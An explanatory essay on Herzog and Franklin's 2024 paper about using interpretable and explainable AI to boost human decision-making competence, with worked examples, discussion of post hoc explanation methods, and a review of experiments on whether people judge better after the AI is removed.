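# Herzog and Franklin on using interpretable and explainable AI to improve human judgment

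## What are boosts, and what makes an AI model interpretable?

"Boosting human competences with interpretable and explainable artificial intelligence" is a 2024 paper by Stefan Herzog and Matija Franklin in the journal *Decision*. Herzog and Franklin ask when AI support leaves its users more competent, because a tool can improve people's decisions while they use it but leave them no better, or even worse, at deciding alone.

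Herzog is a psychologist who also studied management and computer science. He heads the research area "Boosting Decision Making" at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, where he works on decisions that people and AI make together. Matija Franklin came to the subject from research on behavior change at University College London. He is now a research scientist at Google DeepMind, according to his profile on the website of MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers.

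The paper's title joins a word from behavioral policy, "boosting", to a word from machine learning, "interpretable". Both have fairly exact meanings.

### Nudges and boosts

A nudge is a change to the setting of a choice that steers behavior without forbidding options. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who made the term famous in 2008, also exclude significant financial incentives and require that a nudge be easy and cheap to avoid. Putting fruit at eye level in a canteen is a nudge, but banning junk food is not, because a ban removes an option.

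A boost builds a person's competence so that they can make better decisions for themselves. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) define boosts as "interventions that target competences rather than immediate behavior" and say that the person chooses whether to use the new competence. In *Boosting*, a review of the field, Herzog and Hertwig (2025) add that the resulting choices should fit the person's goals and preferences.

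Automatic enrollment in a workplace pension is the standard example of a nudge. The employer signs up every new employee, anyone may leave, and participation rises because many people do nothing. An example of a boost is the Dutch Reach, which Ralph Hertwig describes in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's interview *Beyond Nudging*. Drivers open the car door with the hand farther from it, which makes them turn their shoulders and see any cyclist coming up behind. A red ribbon on the door handle can remind them until the movement becomes a habit.

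The two interventions differ in what happens when they are removed. If the employer drops automatic enrollment, the next new employees will be where their predecessors were before it began, since nobody has learned anything about saving. If the driver removes the ribbon, however, the habit should stay, and it works in any car. Under Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's test, an effective intervention was probably a nudge if behavior goes back to what it was when a policymaker withdraws it, and more likely a boost if the behavior persists. They allow for mixed cases. For example, years of automatic saving might leave a habit that outlasts the default, in which case the nudge has had a boost as a side effect.

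The test works less neatly for what they call short-term boosts. Herzog and Hertwig give a medical example. At a certain clinic 10 percent of walk-in patients have sepsis. Of the patients with sepsis, 80 percent show a particular set of symptoms, and so do 10 percent of the patients without it. How likely is sepsis in someone who has the symptoms? The percentages make this hard, but counting patients makes it easy. Out of 100 patients, 10 have sepsis and 8 of those show the symptoms. Of the other 90, 9 show them too. That makes 17 patients with symptoms, 8 of whom have sepsis:

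8 / (8 + 9) ≈ 47 percent

A health authority that prints the statistics in a leaflet as counts gives readers a short-term boost, which helps them understand the statistics only while they have the leaflet. In 2001 the psychologists Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer taught people to convert percentages into counts themselves. The training took under two hours, and three months later performance had not dropped. This is a long-term boost, the kind that passes the removal test. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff concede that short-term boosts largely overlap with what Sunstein calls educative nudges, such as warnings and nutrition labels.

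At first sight, an explanation that an AI tool shows on screen is much like the leaflet, because it is available only as long as the tool is. Calling it a long-term boost requires evidence that users retain something once the tool is gone, and such evidence is scarce even outside AI. Herzog and Hertwig count very few studies that followed the effects of boosts over time. Hertwig says in the interview that the same gap exists for nudges.

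Self-nudging falls between the two ideas. People learn how nudges work and then change their own surroundings, for example by putting vegetables at eye level in the refrigerator, turning off notifications, or keeping cookies at the back of a high shelf. An app called one sec makes its users wait a few seconds before a distracting app opens. According to Herzog and Hertwig, it reduced how often users opened those apps by 57 percent after six weeks. If users delete one sec, the delay disappears and the old behavior may well return. But they still know how to bring the delay back, which is why Herzog and Hertwig count self-nudging as a boost.

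The philosopher Luc Bovens doubts that boosts are a distinct category. In *The ethics of boost*, Bovens (2025) argues that if I increase my capacities by nudging myself, then I also do so by letting my spouse plan healthier meals, or by voting for a government that nudges me. He points to a trial in which longer family meals led children to eat more fruit and vegetables. Boosting's proponents cite the trial as a success, but on his reading the parent who planned the meal gained a skill while the children were nudged. That seems right, and it suggests that when reading claims about AI, it is useful to ask whose competence grew. A hospital that installs a good diagnostic tool has become more capable, though its doctors may be no more capable than before.

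### What a boost needs from people

A boost works only if the person notices it, understands its purpose and cooperates, whereas a default works even on people who pay no attention to it. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff therefore require that boosts be transparent. Herzog and Hertwig add that a boost is unlikely to work on people who lack either the motivation or the cognitive ability to develop the competence.

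Psychologists have long disputed whether people have that ability. The case for nudging draws on research that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began in the 1970s. It documented systematic errors in human judgment, and many readers took it to show that training rarely corrects them. Herzog and Hertwig answer that the methods shaped the results. In experiments in the 1950s and 1960s, people made many judgments in a row with feedback, and psychologists concluded that people were decent intuitive statisticians. The later experiments mostly posed written puzzles and gave little chance to practice, which on this account is partly why people seem unable to learn. Even if that is right, people won't necessarily learn in any given setting, and an office with an AI tool may offer as little practice and feedback as a written puzzle does.

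The main objection to boosting is that it demands effort, and some people have more to spare than others. Herzog and Hertwig, who are proponents of boosting, see "a serious risk" that the effort needed to get started will shut out less educated or more disadvantaged people. *Boosting decision-making skills*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release for their review, also warns that time-consuming boosts could widen existing inequalities.

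They have several replies. Many boosts take little time to learn. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff list some that take minutes and others that take a few hours, and any driver can learn the Dutch Reach. Some boosts even narrow social gaps, and Herzog and Hertwig cite a short school training in self-regulation that reduced the socioeconomic gap in enrollment in higher education. They also argue that the objection applies to nudges. Opting out of a nudge takes some thought and motivation too, so defaults may most strongly influence the people who have the least of either.

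The last reply shows only that nudges have the same problem. The first two are better, but they concern only particular boosts, and the Dutch Reach is a very easy skill to learn. Learning from an AI tool how to judge credit risk or read an X-ray is much harder, so the objection still mostly holds there, particularly for staff with many cases waiting and no time to study the tool.

Two other criticisms are about the ethics of boosting. Behavioral Scientist's *The Real Opportunities for Empowering People through Behavioral Science* warns of "paternalistic boosting", in which a policymaker picks the skill and assumes that people want it. Bovens, replying to the case for boosting that Hertwig, Michie and colleagues (2025) made in *Moving from nudging to boosting*, thinks that improving people's understanding can conflict with improving outcomes. Breast cancer screening in Britain saves about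 1,300 lives a year, but about 4,000 women a year go through treatment they did not need. If women understood those numbers better, more might decline screening, and more might die. Bovens writes that a health service may want to "boost a bit less to save a few more lives". Even if one rejects that advice, a person's competence and the quality of the result are separate goods, and an AI tool could serve one at the expense of the other.

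### Interpretable and opaque models

An invented example will serve for the terms from machine learning. A clerk at a small bank decides on loans with a points score:

- two years or more in the present job: 2 points
- no missed payment in the past twelve months: 3 points
- monthly repayment below a third of income: 2 points

The bank lends to anyone with 5 points or more. An applicant has held her job for four years, would spend a quarter of her monthly income on repayments, and missed one payment eight months ago. She gets 2 + 0 + 2 = 4 points, so the bank refuses her the loan.

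This score is an interpretable model, meaning that it is simple enough for a person to follow its whole decision rule. The clerk can work out why this applicant failed, and also how applicants she has never met would score. The first and third lines add up to only 4, so an applicant who has missed even one payment always fails, however good the rest of the application is. The clerk can find this by hand and ask whether the bank intended it.

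Suppose the bank replaces the score with a neural network that takes in two hundred facts about each applicant and returns "refuse". The network is an opaque model, often called a black box, because nobody at the bank can follow how it gets from input to output. To help the clerk, the bank buys a second program, which fits a simpler pattern to thousands of the network's past decisions and prints a list of "important features" beside each new one. For our applicant, the list contains missed payment, length of employment, and income.

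The list is a post hoc explanation, an account of an opaque model's output produced by a separate method after the model is built. Although it reads much like the points score, it has no points or threshold, so the clerk can't use it to work out the next case. It may also be wrong. Suppose the network ignores missed payments but responds to overdrafts. People who miss payments also tend to have overdrafts, so the second program, which uses only the pattern in past decisions, puts missed payments at the top of the list. The clerk could catch this error by deleting the missed payment from the file and running the network again. If the result is still a refusal and nothing in the network's calculation has changed, the list was wrong about missed payments.

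A faithful explanation matches what the model computes. The list in the example fails that standard, though it would seem sensible to most loan officers. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) warn in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* that false but convincing explanations create unwarranted confidence in the model. They describe two camps in the field. One holds that people can explain only models designed to be explainable, and the other that methods can explain black boxes after the fact. The points score avoids the problem of false explanations because the clerk reads the same rule that determines the decision. Post hoc explanations need to be checked for faithfulness case by case, because different explainers have systematically disagreed about the same decision by the same model, according to research cited in *The Future of Human-Centric Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)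 is not Post-Hoc Explanations*.

A faithful explanation alone does not make a model interpretable, either. A corrected list with overdrafts at the top would be accurate but incomplete, and the clerk still could not reconstruct the network's decision from it. Herzog and Franklin prefer simple, transparent models wherever feasible.

Before the 2024 paper, Franklin (2022) had already asked, in *The Influence of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, which kinds of AI explanation act as nudges and which as boosts. A local explanation, such as the clerk's list, covers a single decision. He places it near nudges because it provides a little relevant information when the user must decide whether to trust the tool. A global explanation covers what influences the model's results across all cases, and a counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the result ("with no missed payment,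 approved"). He places both nearer to boosts because a user might learn from them what matters in the task or when the tool is likely to err.

Franklin offers this as a proposal about what explanations could do. But he also reports that in his work with Amanda Ferguson and David Lagnado, the more detailed an explanation was, the less useful and trustworthy people found it. An explanation with enough detail to teach someone can still be too much for them to take in.

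Franklin suggests settling the matter with the removal test in a new setting. Doctors would look for pneumonia on X-rays in one of four groups: without AI, with AI, with AI plus a local explanation, or with AI plus a global one. Two weeks later, they would all repeat the task without AI. Franklin would take it as a sign of learning if the doctors who had used AI did as well as they had with it. That isn't sufficient, because the same result would appear if the tool had never helped them. Showing that they learned requires comparing their performance after the AI is removed with that of the doctors who never had it.

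## Why do Herzog and Franklin prefer interpretable models?

Herzog's research group makes its case for simple models in a few sentences of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Boosting Decision Making*, a web page that lists the 2024 paper among its references. With the claim about accuracy filled in from the review by Herzog and Hertwig, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can tell a sensible model from a flawed one only if they know which features drive its predictions, and how.
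2. An opaque model does not reveal this, and a post hoc explanation of it may be wrong.
3. An interpretable model has its whole rule in plain view, so experts can check the rule and catch its mistakes.
4. Experts can also learn such a rule well enough to judge accurately without the model.
5. In many tasks, some simple model is about as accurate as the complex ones.
6. Therefore, anyone who wants AI to leave its users more competent should choose a simple model wherever one is feasible.

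The doubt about post hoc explanations comes from computer scientists, especially Cynthia Rudin of Duke University. Herzog and Hertwig also cite her work on accuracy.

The argument concerns two skills, judging whether an AI system deserves trust and unaided judgment, meaning how well a person does the task without the AI. A person can have either skill without the other. An auditor might read a model's rule, reject the model because of a bad threshold, and remember none of the rule a week later. A trainee might memorize the same rule without questioning it and then repeat its mistakes from memory, so it matters that people check a model before they learn from it.

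### Four kinds of explanation

In the 2022 paper that sorted explanations into nudges and boosts, Franklin started with a neural network and asked what kind of explanation to add to it. He covered local, global, counterfactual and concept-based explanations, and he also placed the concept-based ones near nudges. The examples below are invented and describe a tool that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays.

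| Kind of explanation | What a doctor might see | Nearer to a |
|---|---|---|
| Local: what mattered in this case | A heat map marking the part of this X-ray that raised the score most | nudge |
| Concept-based: this output in terms of ideas people already use | "Fluid in the lung: strong. Enlarged heart: weak." | nudge |
| Global: what matters across all cases | A chart showing that cloudy patches low in the lungs count most and the patient's age hardly counts | boost |
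| Counterfactual: what would have changed the output | "Without the cloudy patch at lower left: no pneumonia" | boost |

Counterfactual and global explanations are both close to boosts, and each corresponds to one of the two competences. Counterfactual explanations could help doctors judge the tool, and global explanations could help them judge the X-ray.

The distinction between the two groups isn't sharp, though. A counterfactual explanation covers a single patient, just as a heat map does, and a doctor who has seen heat maps for five hundred patients may well notice what they have in common. Franklin acknowledges that people can learn how an AI tool decides by spotting patterns in its outputs, even without an explanation.

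The group's argument starts with the choice of model, one step earlier than Franklin did. Herzog still sees a use for explanations, though. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025), with Herzog as last author, cites his work with Franklin for the idea that explainable AI can direct people to the relevant features of a task and even indicate how the AI uses them. The explanation has to be correct for this to help.

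### Why a post hoc explanation can mislead

LIME is one of the two leading methods for explaining single decisions. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, illustrate it with Steve, a loan applicant whom a black-box model has rejected. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of Steve's application, runs them through the model, and fits a linear formula to the results. The formula's weights on factors such as income and debt are the explanation.

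The trouble is that a straight line can touch a curve at one point but can't follow it everywhere. Suppose the black box computes risk as (n − 4)², where n is the number of credit cards an applicant holds, and the bank refuses anyone above 3. Both very few cards and very many count as risky. Steve has 6 cards, so his risk is 4 and the bank refuses him. The straight line that touches the curve at his position is

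risk ≈ 4n − 20

which means that each extra card adds 4 points. This works well enough for people like Steve. For an applicant with 7 cards the line gives 8 and the black box gives 9. But Stacey has only 1 card. The black box gives her a risk of 9 and the bank refuses her, while Steve's line would put her at −16 and give her the loan.

LIME would fit a new line for Stacey, and that line would correctly show that another card would lower her risk. Each explanation can be right about its own case, but together they can mislead a clerk who tries to learn from them. After fifty applicants like Steve, the clerk will have learned "fewer cards, less risk" and will misjudge Stacey.

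SHAP, the other leading method, uses an idea from game theory for dividing a bill. In the example that Babic and colleagues give, Alice and Bob share a ride that costs $20. If Alice calls the car, it costs $10 and Bob's joining adds $10. If Bob calls it, it costs $15 and Alice's joining adds $5. Averaging over the two orders gives each person's share:

Alice: (10 + 5) / 2 = $7.50
Bob: (15 + 10) / 2 = $12.50

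SHAP divides a model's output among the facts about an applicant, much as riders split a fare. The shares add up to the right total, but nobody could work out from them how the model calculates its output. Franklin gives SHAP as an example of a global explanation, and analysts do average its shares over many cases, but those averages still don't give a person a rule to apply to the next applicant.

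Heat maps on images have had worse failures. *The Allure of Simplicity (2023)*, a philosophical paper on medical AI, cites a 2018 study in which Julius Adebayo and colleagues scrambled what a network had learned and found that some heat-map methods still produced much the same maps. Those maps can't have been showing what the network had learned. Franklin also cites researchers who deliberately built misleading explanations and found that they could raise trust in a model and fool experts in the field.

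An interpretable model, like the bank clerk's points score, needs no separate explanation that could be wrong. Seminar slides by appliedAI, a German AI organization, summarize Rudin's point that anyone who explains a black box has to trust two models. The slides also list unjust parole decisions caused by typing errors. With a points score, a prisoner's lawyer could add up the points and find the typo.

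This works only if people are allowed to see the rule. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) points out that companies often want to keep a model secret to protect its value, and looks for ways to explain single decisions faithfully without letting outsiders copy the whole model. That may suit a lender, but it gives up much of what Herzog's group wants, because outsiders who can't reconstruct a rule also can't learn it or check it from end to end.

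### The bank-failure tree

The group's own example is a decision tree for spotting banks at risk of failure. It comes from a team of economists and psychologists, several of them at the Bank of England. Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2014), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, published the first version of the research, and a journal version followed in 2021. The tree, as Herzog and Hertwig reproduce it, has four questions:

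1. Is the leverage ratio (the bank's own capital as a share of its assets) below 4.1 percent? If yes, red flag. If no, go on.
2. Is the market-based capital ratio (which uses the stock-market value of the bank) below 16.8 percent? If no, green flag. If yes, go on.
3. Is wholesale funding (money borrowed from financial markets and institutions, not from ordinary depositors) below $177 billion? If no, red flag. If yes, go on.
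4. Are loans more than 1.4 times deposits? If yes, red flag. If no, green flag.

An invented bank has a leverage ratio of 5 percent, a market-based capital ratio of 12 percent, $60 billion of wholesale funding, $160 billion of loans and $100 billion of deposits. It passes the first question. Its market-based ratio is too low for a green flag at the second, so it goes on to the third, where its wholesale funding is low enough to send it to the fourth. Its loans are 1.6 times its deposits, so it gets a red flag. With $120 billion of deposits, the ratio would have been 1.33 and the bank would have got a green flag. The examiner has produced a local and a counterfactual explanation by hand, and both are certain to be faithful to the model.

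She can also look for mistakes in the tree itself. A bank that passes the first two questions gets a green flag however heavily it depends on wholesale funding. Share prices can be high shortly before a crash, so she might want to apply the funding questions to those banks as well. The $177 billion threshold is a fixed sum, so inflation will push more and more sound banks over it, while a small bank funded entirely by wholesale borrowing will never reach it. She could replace the sum with a share of the bank's assets, run both versions on past cases, and see which flags change.

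Finally, she can memorize the tree, because it has only four questions and four numbers. With a bank's accounts in front of her, she would reach the same verdict as the tree every time.

An examiner who learned the tree perfectly would also repeat its mistakes. The tree gave a red flag to 82 percent of the banks that failed in the 2008 financial crisis, but also to half of those that survived. Tossing a coin would have flagged half of each group. Suppose that 20 out of 100 banks are going to fail. The tree would flag about 16 of them, plus 40 of the 80 sound ones, so fewer than three in ten red flags would be correct. That's useful for deciding which banks to examine first, but a red flag alone isn't enough reason to close a bank.

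### Are simple models accurate enough?

Herzog and Hertwig report that the tree performed about as well as a more complex model, a logistic regression, which is a standard statistical method that adds up weighted indicators. According to the summary of *Taking uncertainty seriously*, such trees can do as well as regressions that need more information. But regression is hardly a black box, so the bank example doesn't show whether a short tree can match a neural network.

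A better test is a hospital checklist that predicts a patient will be readmitted within 30 days if at least three of six items apply, such as a stay of eight days or more, or an admission in the past year. In figures that Herzog and Hertwig cite from a 2021 study, the checklist did about as well as two other models, though all three were wrong about a third of the time. On cases held back for testing, the error rate was 34 percent for the checklist, 33 percent for a regression, and 37 percent for XGBoost, a black box that combines many decision trees.

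The shared failure may help explain why simple models can compete. Whether a patient returns depends partly on things that no hospital record contains, such as a fall at home. If no model can predict those, many different models will be about equally accurate. Herzog and Hertwig adopt an argument from Rudin's research group that when a large set of models is about equally accurate, it will often contain a simple one. Complex models can also overfit, learning accidents of their training data and then doing worse on new cases. Financial crises are rare, and extreme losses are more common than standard models assume. *Taking uncertainty seriously* found that simple methods can outperform complex ones under these conditions when regulators calculate how much capital banks need.

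Rudin had made the general case for interpretable models in 2019, in a paper that urged people to use them for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI’s Black Boxes* (2023) introduces her as someone who rejects the common assumption that a model simple enough to understand would be too weak to be useful.

A good simple model can be hard to find even where one exists. According to its abstract in the NOMIS Foundation's *Publications in Decision by NOMIS researchers* (2024), a 2024 article in *Decision* uses computational learning theory to argue that converting a predictive model into an equally accurate interpretable one is sometimes intractable, which roughly means that no feasible amount of computing would do it. In easier cases, black boxes can help with the search. In *Combining white box models, black box machines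 and human interventions*, Gadzinski and Castello used post hoc explanations of complex models to make decision trees for short-term loans more accurate while keeping them readable. This seems a sensible use for post hoc explanations, because a wrong one makes the tree somewhat less accurate but is never given to the loan officer as a false reason for a decision.

Babic and colleagues object that the approach does not scale. They call interpretable models "laudable where they can be developed", but say they are hard to build for text and images, and that some complex models may have no equally good simple alternative. They suggest looking at whether a few numbers can capture what matters in the data. For banks they can, because accountants have already summarized millions of transactions as ratios that mean something to an examiner. An X-ray consists of millions of pixels that mean nothing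 individually, so four questions about pixels are not enough to detect pneumonia.

So Rudin is largely right about data that comes in tables with meaningful columns, such as credit files, hospital records and bank accounts. Babic and colleagues are right about free text and the large language models that process it. Images fall in between. In an interview with Gulan, a news magazine, Rudin describes neural networks whose explanations compare parts of pictures: "This bird looks like that bird because its head is similar." A birdwatcher could learn from that where to look. But a large network still determines what counts as similar so, unlike with the bank tree, nobody can follow the whole rule.

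Herzog's group asks for simple models only "wherever feasible", so the objection limits where their argument applies but doesn't refute it. Babic and colleagues disagree more fundamentally, because they deny that trust requires understanding. Doctors still don't fully know how acetaminophen relieves pain, but people trust it because of trials and regulators. They argue that people can likewise trust a model that is reliable and ethically justified, even if nobody can readily understand it.

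They also deny that understanding is enough for trust. A simple, open rule for allocating donor organs might be fair in every respect except that it marks down patients who drive red sports cars, and anyone who understood the rule would trust it less. This objection fails against Herzog's group, because a reader who spots the sports-car clause and withdraws their trust has done what the group hopes for. But seeing a rule doesn't guarantee that people will spot what is wrong with it, and Skirzynski et al. (2024), in *On Interpretability and Overreliance*, found that interpretable models can lead to overreliance too.

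The acetaminophen example is stronger, but it applies to only one of the two competences. A hospital can learn from good trials that an opaque X-ray tool deserves trust, perhaps more dependably than from any doctor's reading of its rules, but the trials don't improve the doctor's ability to read an X-ray when the tool is down.

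## Do people judge better on their own after using AI that explains itself?

To find out whether an AI tool has boosted its users, researchers have to take it away, as in Franklin's proposed pneumonia experiment. A full test has four steps:

1. Everyone judges some cases alone.
2. A random half work through further cases with the AI, while the others work through the same cases without it.
3. The researchers remove the AI, and everyone judges new cases alone.
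4. Some weeks later, everyone judges more new cases alone.

The cases have to be new because people can remember an answer without having learned anything about the task. The delay separates a lasting skill from something people only remember for a few minutes. The group without AI shows how much people improve through practice alone. Here are some invented scores for doctors reading X-rays:

| Group | Alone, before | During practice | Alone, afterwards |
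|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60% | 62% | 64% |
| AI tool A | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| AI tool B | 60% | 74% | 71% |

A hospital that tracked only accuracy in use would buy tool A. But its doctors end up exactly where they started, while the doctors who merely practiced gained 4 points. Subtracting that gain leaves each tool's effect on unaided judgment:

tool A: (60 − 60) − (64 − 60) = −4 points
tool B: (71 − 60) − (64 − 60) = +7 points

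Tool A's doctors haven't lost any skill they had, but they missed out on what ordinary practice would have taught them.

### Explanations next to a recommendation

In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) ran a short version of this test on nutrition. Participants saw two meals and picked the one with more of a given nutrient, such as fat or fiber. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are high in fat, and each fact came up in three questions: one before any help, one with help, and one afterwards. The help came from a simulated AI called the "Meal Assistant", which stated the fact and recommended one of the meals, always correctly.

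Improvement was scored as a share of the possible gain, so someone who goes from 50 percent correct to 70 percent has gained 20 of the 50 possible points and scores 0.4. When participants could see the assistant's recommendation and explanation, they improved by 0.34, twice as much as on questions without help. On later questions without the assistant, they improved by only 0.21. That was not significantly better than the 0.19 for facts on which they had received only outcome feedback (being told after answering whether they were right).

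The facts were easy enough to learn. When participants answered alone and then got outcome feedback along with the same explanation, they improved by 0.33 on the later questions. In a third experiment, the assistant stated the fact but left the choice of meal to the participant. People did well with this help, and afterwards they had improved by 0.34, compared with 0.14 with outcome feedback alone. The result held when Gajos and Mamykina repeated the experiment on new participants. They think that people who receive only a fact have to work out which meal it favors, a step they can skip when they receive the answer.

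Their second experiment fits this account less well. Participants chose a meal before seeing the AI's recommendation and explanation, and could then change their choice. Although they had already thought about the question, they learned no more than with outcome feedback alone. Perhaps, as Gajos and Mamykina suggest, people study feedback on their own answer more closely than a suggestion from an AI.

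The whole quiz took about six minutes, so the experiments can't show whether the learning lasted. They also don't help in choosing between interpretable and opaque models, because there was no model to explain and the "explanations" were facts about food.

### Explaining why the likely mistake is wrong

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, looked for a kind of explanation that teaches people even when it comes with a recommendation. A contrastive explanation shows why the AI's answer is better than another answer, called the foil. They proposed using the answer the person probably had in mind as the foil.

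Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. One of them, Natalie, is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she likes indoor group activities. The AI suggests Pilates. The one-sided explanation lists only points in favor of Pilates, including that it suits her fitness and her tastes. The contrastive explanation compares Pilates with resistance training, which "many people" would choose. According to this explanation, resistance training may build more muscle, but Pilates does more for flexibility.

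To predict the human answer, the researchers fitted the same scoring formula separately to the choices of an exercise expert and of laypeople. The formula rates how well an exercise matches the person on each point, multiplies each rating by a weight, and adds up the results. In an invented example, Pilates gets 0.5 for muscle, 1 for flexibility and 1 for being indoors, while resistance training gets 1, 0 and 1. The expert's weights are 2, 3 and 1, and the laypeople's are 4, 1 and 1.

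expert: Pilates 1 + 3 + 1 = 5; resistance training 2 + 0 + 1 = 3
laypeople: Pilates 2 + 1 + 1 = 4; resistance training 4 + 0 + 1 = 5

So the AI suggests Pilates, and the explanation compares it with resistance training, the foil. Using the expert's weights, Pilates scores 3 points higher on flexibility, 1 point lower on muscle, and the same on being indoors. The explanation therefore covers flexibility and muscle and leaves out the rest. GPT-4, a large language model, turned the comparison into prose.

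The experiment had 628 participants in five groups. Everyone judged five cases alone, then 14 with their group's kind of help, then five more alone. The last column of the table gives the difference, in standard deviations, from the group without AI. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Group | What participants saw | Correct alone, afterwards | Effect against no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
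| No AI | The case only | 32% | – |
| One-sided | The AI's choice and the reasons for it | 39% | 0.30 (not significant) |
| Contrastive, random foil | The AI's choice against a random exercise | 41% | 0.40 |
| Contrastive, own answer | The AI's choice against the participant's first answer | 43% | 0.47 |
| Contrastive, predicted foil | The AI's choice against the likely human answer | 47% | 0.65 |

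People can still learn when an AI gives them a recommendation. The predicted foil beat the one-sided explanation by 0.35 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.11 to 0.60), or about 0.4 more right answers per person in a test of five questions. While people had the AI, their accuracy was 56 percent with the predicted foil and 58 percent with one-sided explanations, a difference of −0.15 standard deviations that was not significant.

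It is less clear whether the benefit came from predicting the person's mistake. The advantage over a random foil was only marginally significant (p = 0.09), so perhaps any comparison gets people to think. Buçinca and colleagues reply that even a random exercise was usually a fairly sensible choice in this task, which would make the two conditions hard to distinguish.

One-sided explanations may also teach people something. The confidence interval for their effect, 0.03 to 0.57, excludes zero, though the result was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But the researchers removed people who scored near chance or kept picking the same exercise from the four groups with AI, and not from the group without it. This could make all four AI groups look better than the group without AI, though it shouldn't much affect how they compare with each other.

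Participants who felt more competent had not learned more. In the four of 14 cases where the AI was wrong, people whose explanations used the predicted foil followed its suggestion 58 percent of the time, as often as people given one-sided explanations.

As in the nutrition quiz, the final test came right after the practice, so the experiment doesn't show whether the skill lasts. The scoring formula behind the suggestions is simple enough to count as an interpretable model, but participants never saw it. The experiment therefore compares ways of explaining a hidden rule and can't show what people would have learned from seeing the rule itself.

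### Adjusting the help to the person

If some kinds of help teach and others mainly raise accuracy, a tool could switch between them. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues tried this on a similar exercise task in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2024; journal version 2026). The tool could give no help, a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, or help on request. The researchers first gave 142 people a random mix of these, then used reinforcement learning on the records to find which kind of help earned the most reward in each situation. One version rewarded correct answers in the moment, and another rewarded correct answers on a final test without AI.

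The researchers also took into account how much each participant enjoys thinking hard, which psychologists call need for cognition. These are the results of the first experiment, with 316 people:

| Kind of help | Correct with AI: high need / low need | Correct alone, afterwards: high need / low need |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen for accuracy | 75% / 70% | 61% / 56% |
| Chosen for learning | 66% / 68% | 61% / 66% |
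| Always a recommendation and an explanation | 67% / 65% | 63% / 64% |

Help chosen for accuracy improved aided accuracy, as intended, but it also led to the worst unaided scores among people with a low need for cognition. This is the same pattern as with tool A. In this group, help chosen for learning led to significantly better unaided scores, but only compared with help chosen for accuracy. It did no better than always giving a recommendation and an explanation.

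In a second experiment with 964 people, the accuracy gains appeared again, but the difference in learning between the two versions did not. Buçinca and colleagues attribute this to a lack of good teaching options, because the only method they knew to have experimental support was giving an explanation without a recommendation. Neither experiment had a group without AI, so they can't show whether anyone learned more than they would have from practice alone.

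Even that method can lead people to overrely on the AI, a drawback the nutrition quiz could not reveal because its assistant never made mistakes. An earlier version of the paper, *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), reports that people overrelied on the AI more when they got an explanation alone than with any other kind of help. Working out the answer from an explanation may help people learn, but it doesn't seem to help them notice when the explanation is wrong.

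### Losing a skill

These experiments were too short for anyone to lose a skill they already had, so the evidence of skill loss comes from longer use. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study by Rinta-Kahila and others of accountants who had relied for years on software for managing fixed assets. The decline in their skills became apparent only after the software was discontinued, which suggests that an organization may not notice the loss while the tool is in use.

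Using AI can also leave students worse at working on their own. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) cites two studies from 2025. In one, unrestricted help from generative AI lowered high school students' performance in mathematics when they worked without it. In the other, a structured AI tutor improved learning. The students and tasks differed, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it fits the nutrition results in suggesting that what people learn depends a lot on whether the tool leaves them some of the work.

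### Showing people the whole rule

*Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids* (2022) comes closest to what Herzog and Franklin prefer. In it, Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues used AI to find a good strategy for a simple planning game, simplified the strategy into a logical formula, and translated the formula into instructions that a person can read in a few seconds.

In one task, participants chose among three mortgages. Each had one interest rate for the first year, another for the next five years and a third for the last 25. All nine rates were hidden, and participants could uncover three. The aid's instructions were to "click the most long-term interest rates that you have not clicked yet", and to stop after seeing them all or finding the lowest possible rate. This is good advice because the last period makes up most of the loan. The 55 of 109 participants who had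 the aid chose the cheapest mortgage 81 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for the others. In a second task, planning a cheap road trip, the aid raised the average score from 237 to 276 points.

The interpretable rule produced large gains, but the instructions stayed on the screen in every round, so the aid is at best a short-term boost, like the leaflet with the sepsis statistics. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that participants may simply have followed the instructions, and leave it to future research to test whether they learned anything.

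Herzog and Franklin do describe related work that tested people on a different task afterwards. Callaway and others built a computer tutor that used the same kind of AI-discovered strategy. It praised people for good planning moves and made them wait after bad ones, and they later planned better in a new environment. However, they learned from feedback on their own moves rather than from reading a rule.

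Another of Becker's experiments suggests that decision trees can be hard to follow. Of 42 people, half got a strategy as a flowchart and half got it as step-by-step instructions. With the instructions, 85 percent of people's clicks followed the strategy, compared with 69 percent with the flowchart, which also took people about 50 percent longer to use. This flowchart was unusually awkward because people had to think of a move and then check whether it was allowed. The bank-failure tree is probably easier to use because it leads straight to a verdict. Still, people may often make mistakes when using a rule that they can follow in principle.

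Some of these studies tested people after taking the AI away, but the only one that showed people a complete rule kept it available throughout. The exercise task would be a good way to test how people judge after they lose access to such a rule. One group could work with the scoring formula in view, another with an equally accurate opaque model and post hoc explanations, and a third without AI. A few weeks later, all three groups would choose exercises for new people without help.

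## Does understanding an AI system make people better at overseeing it?

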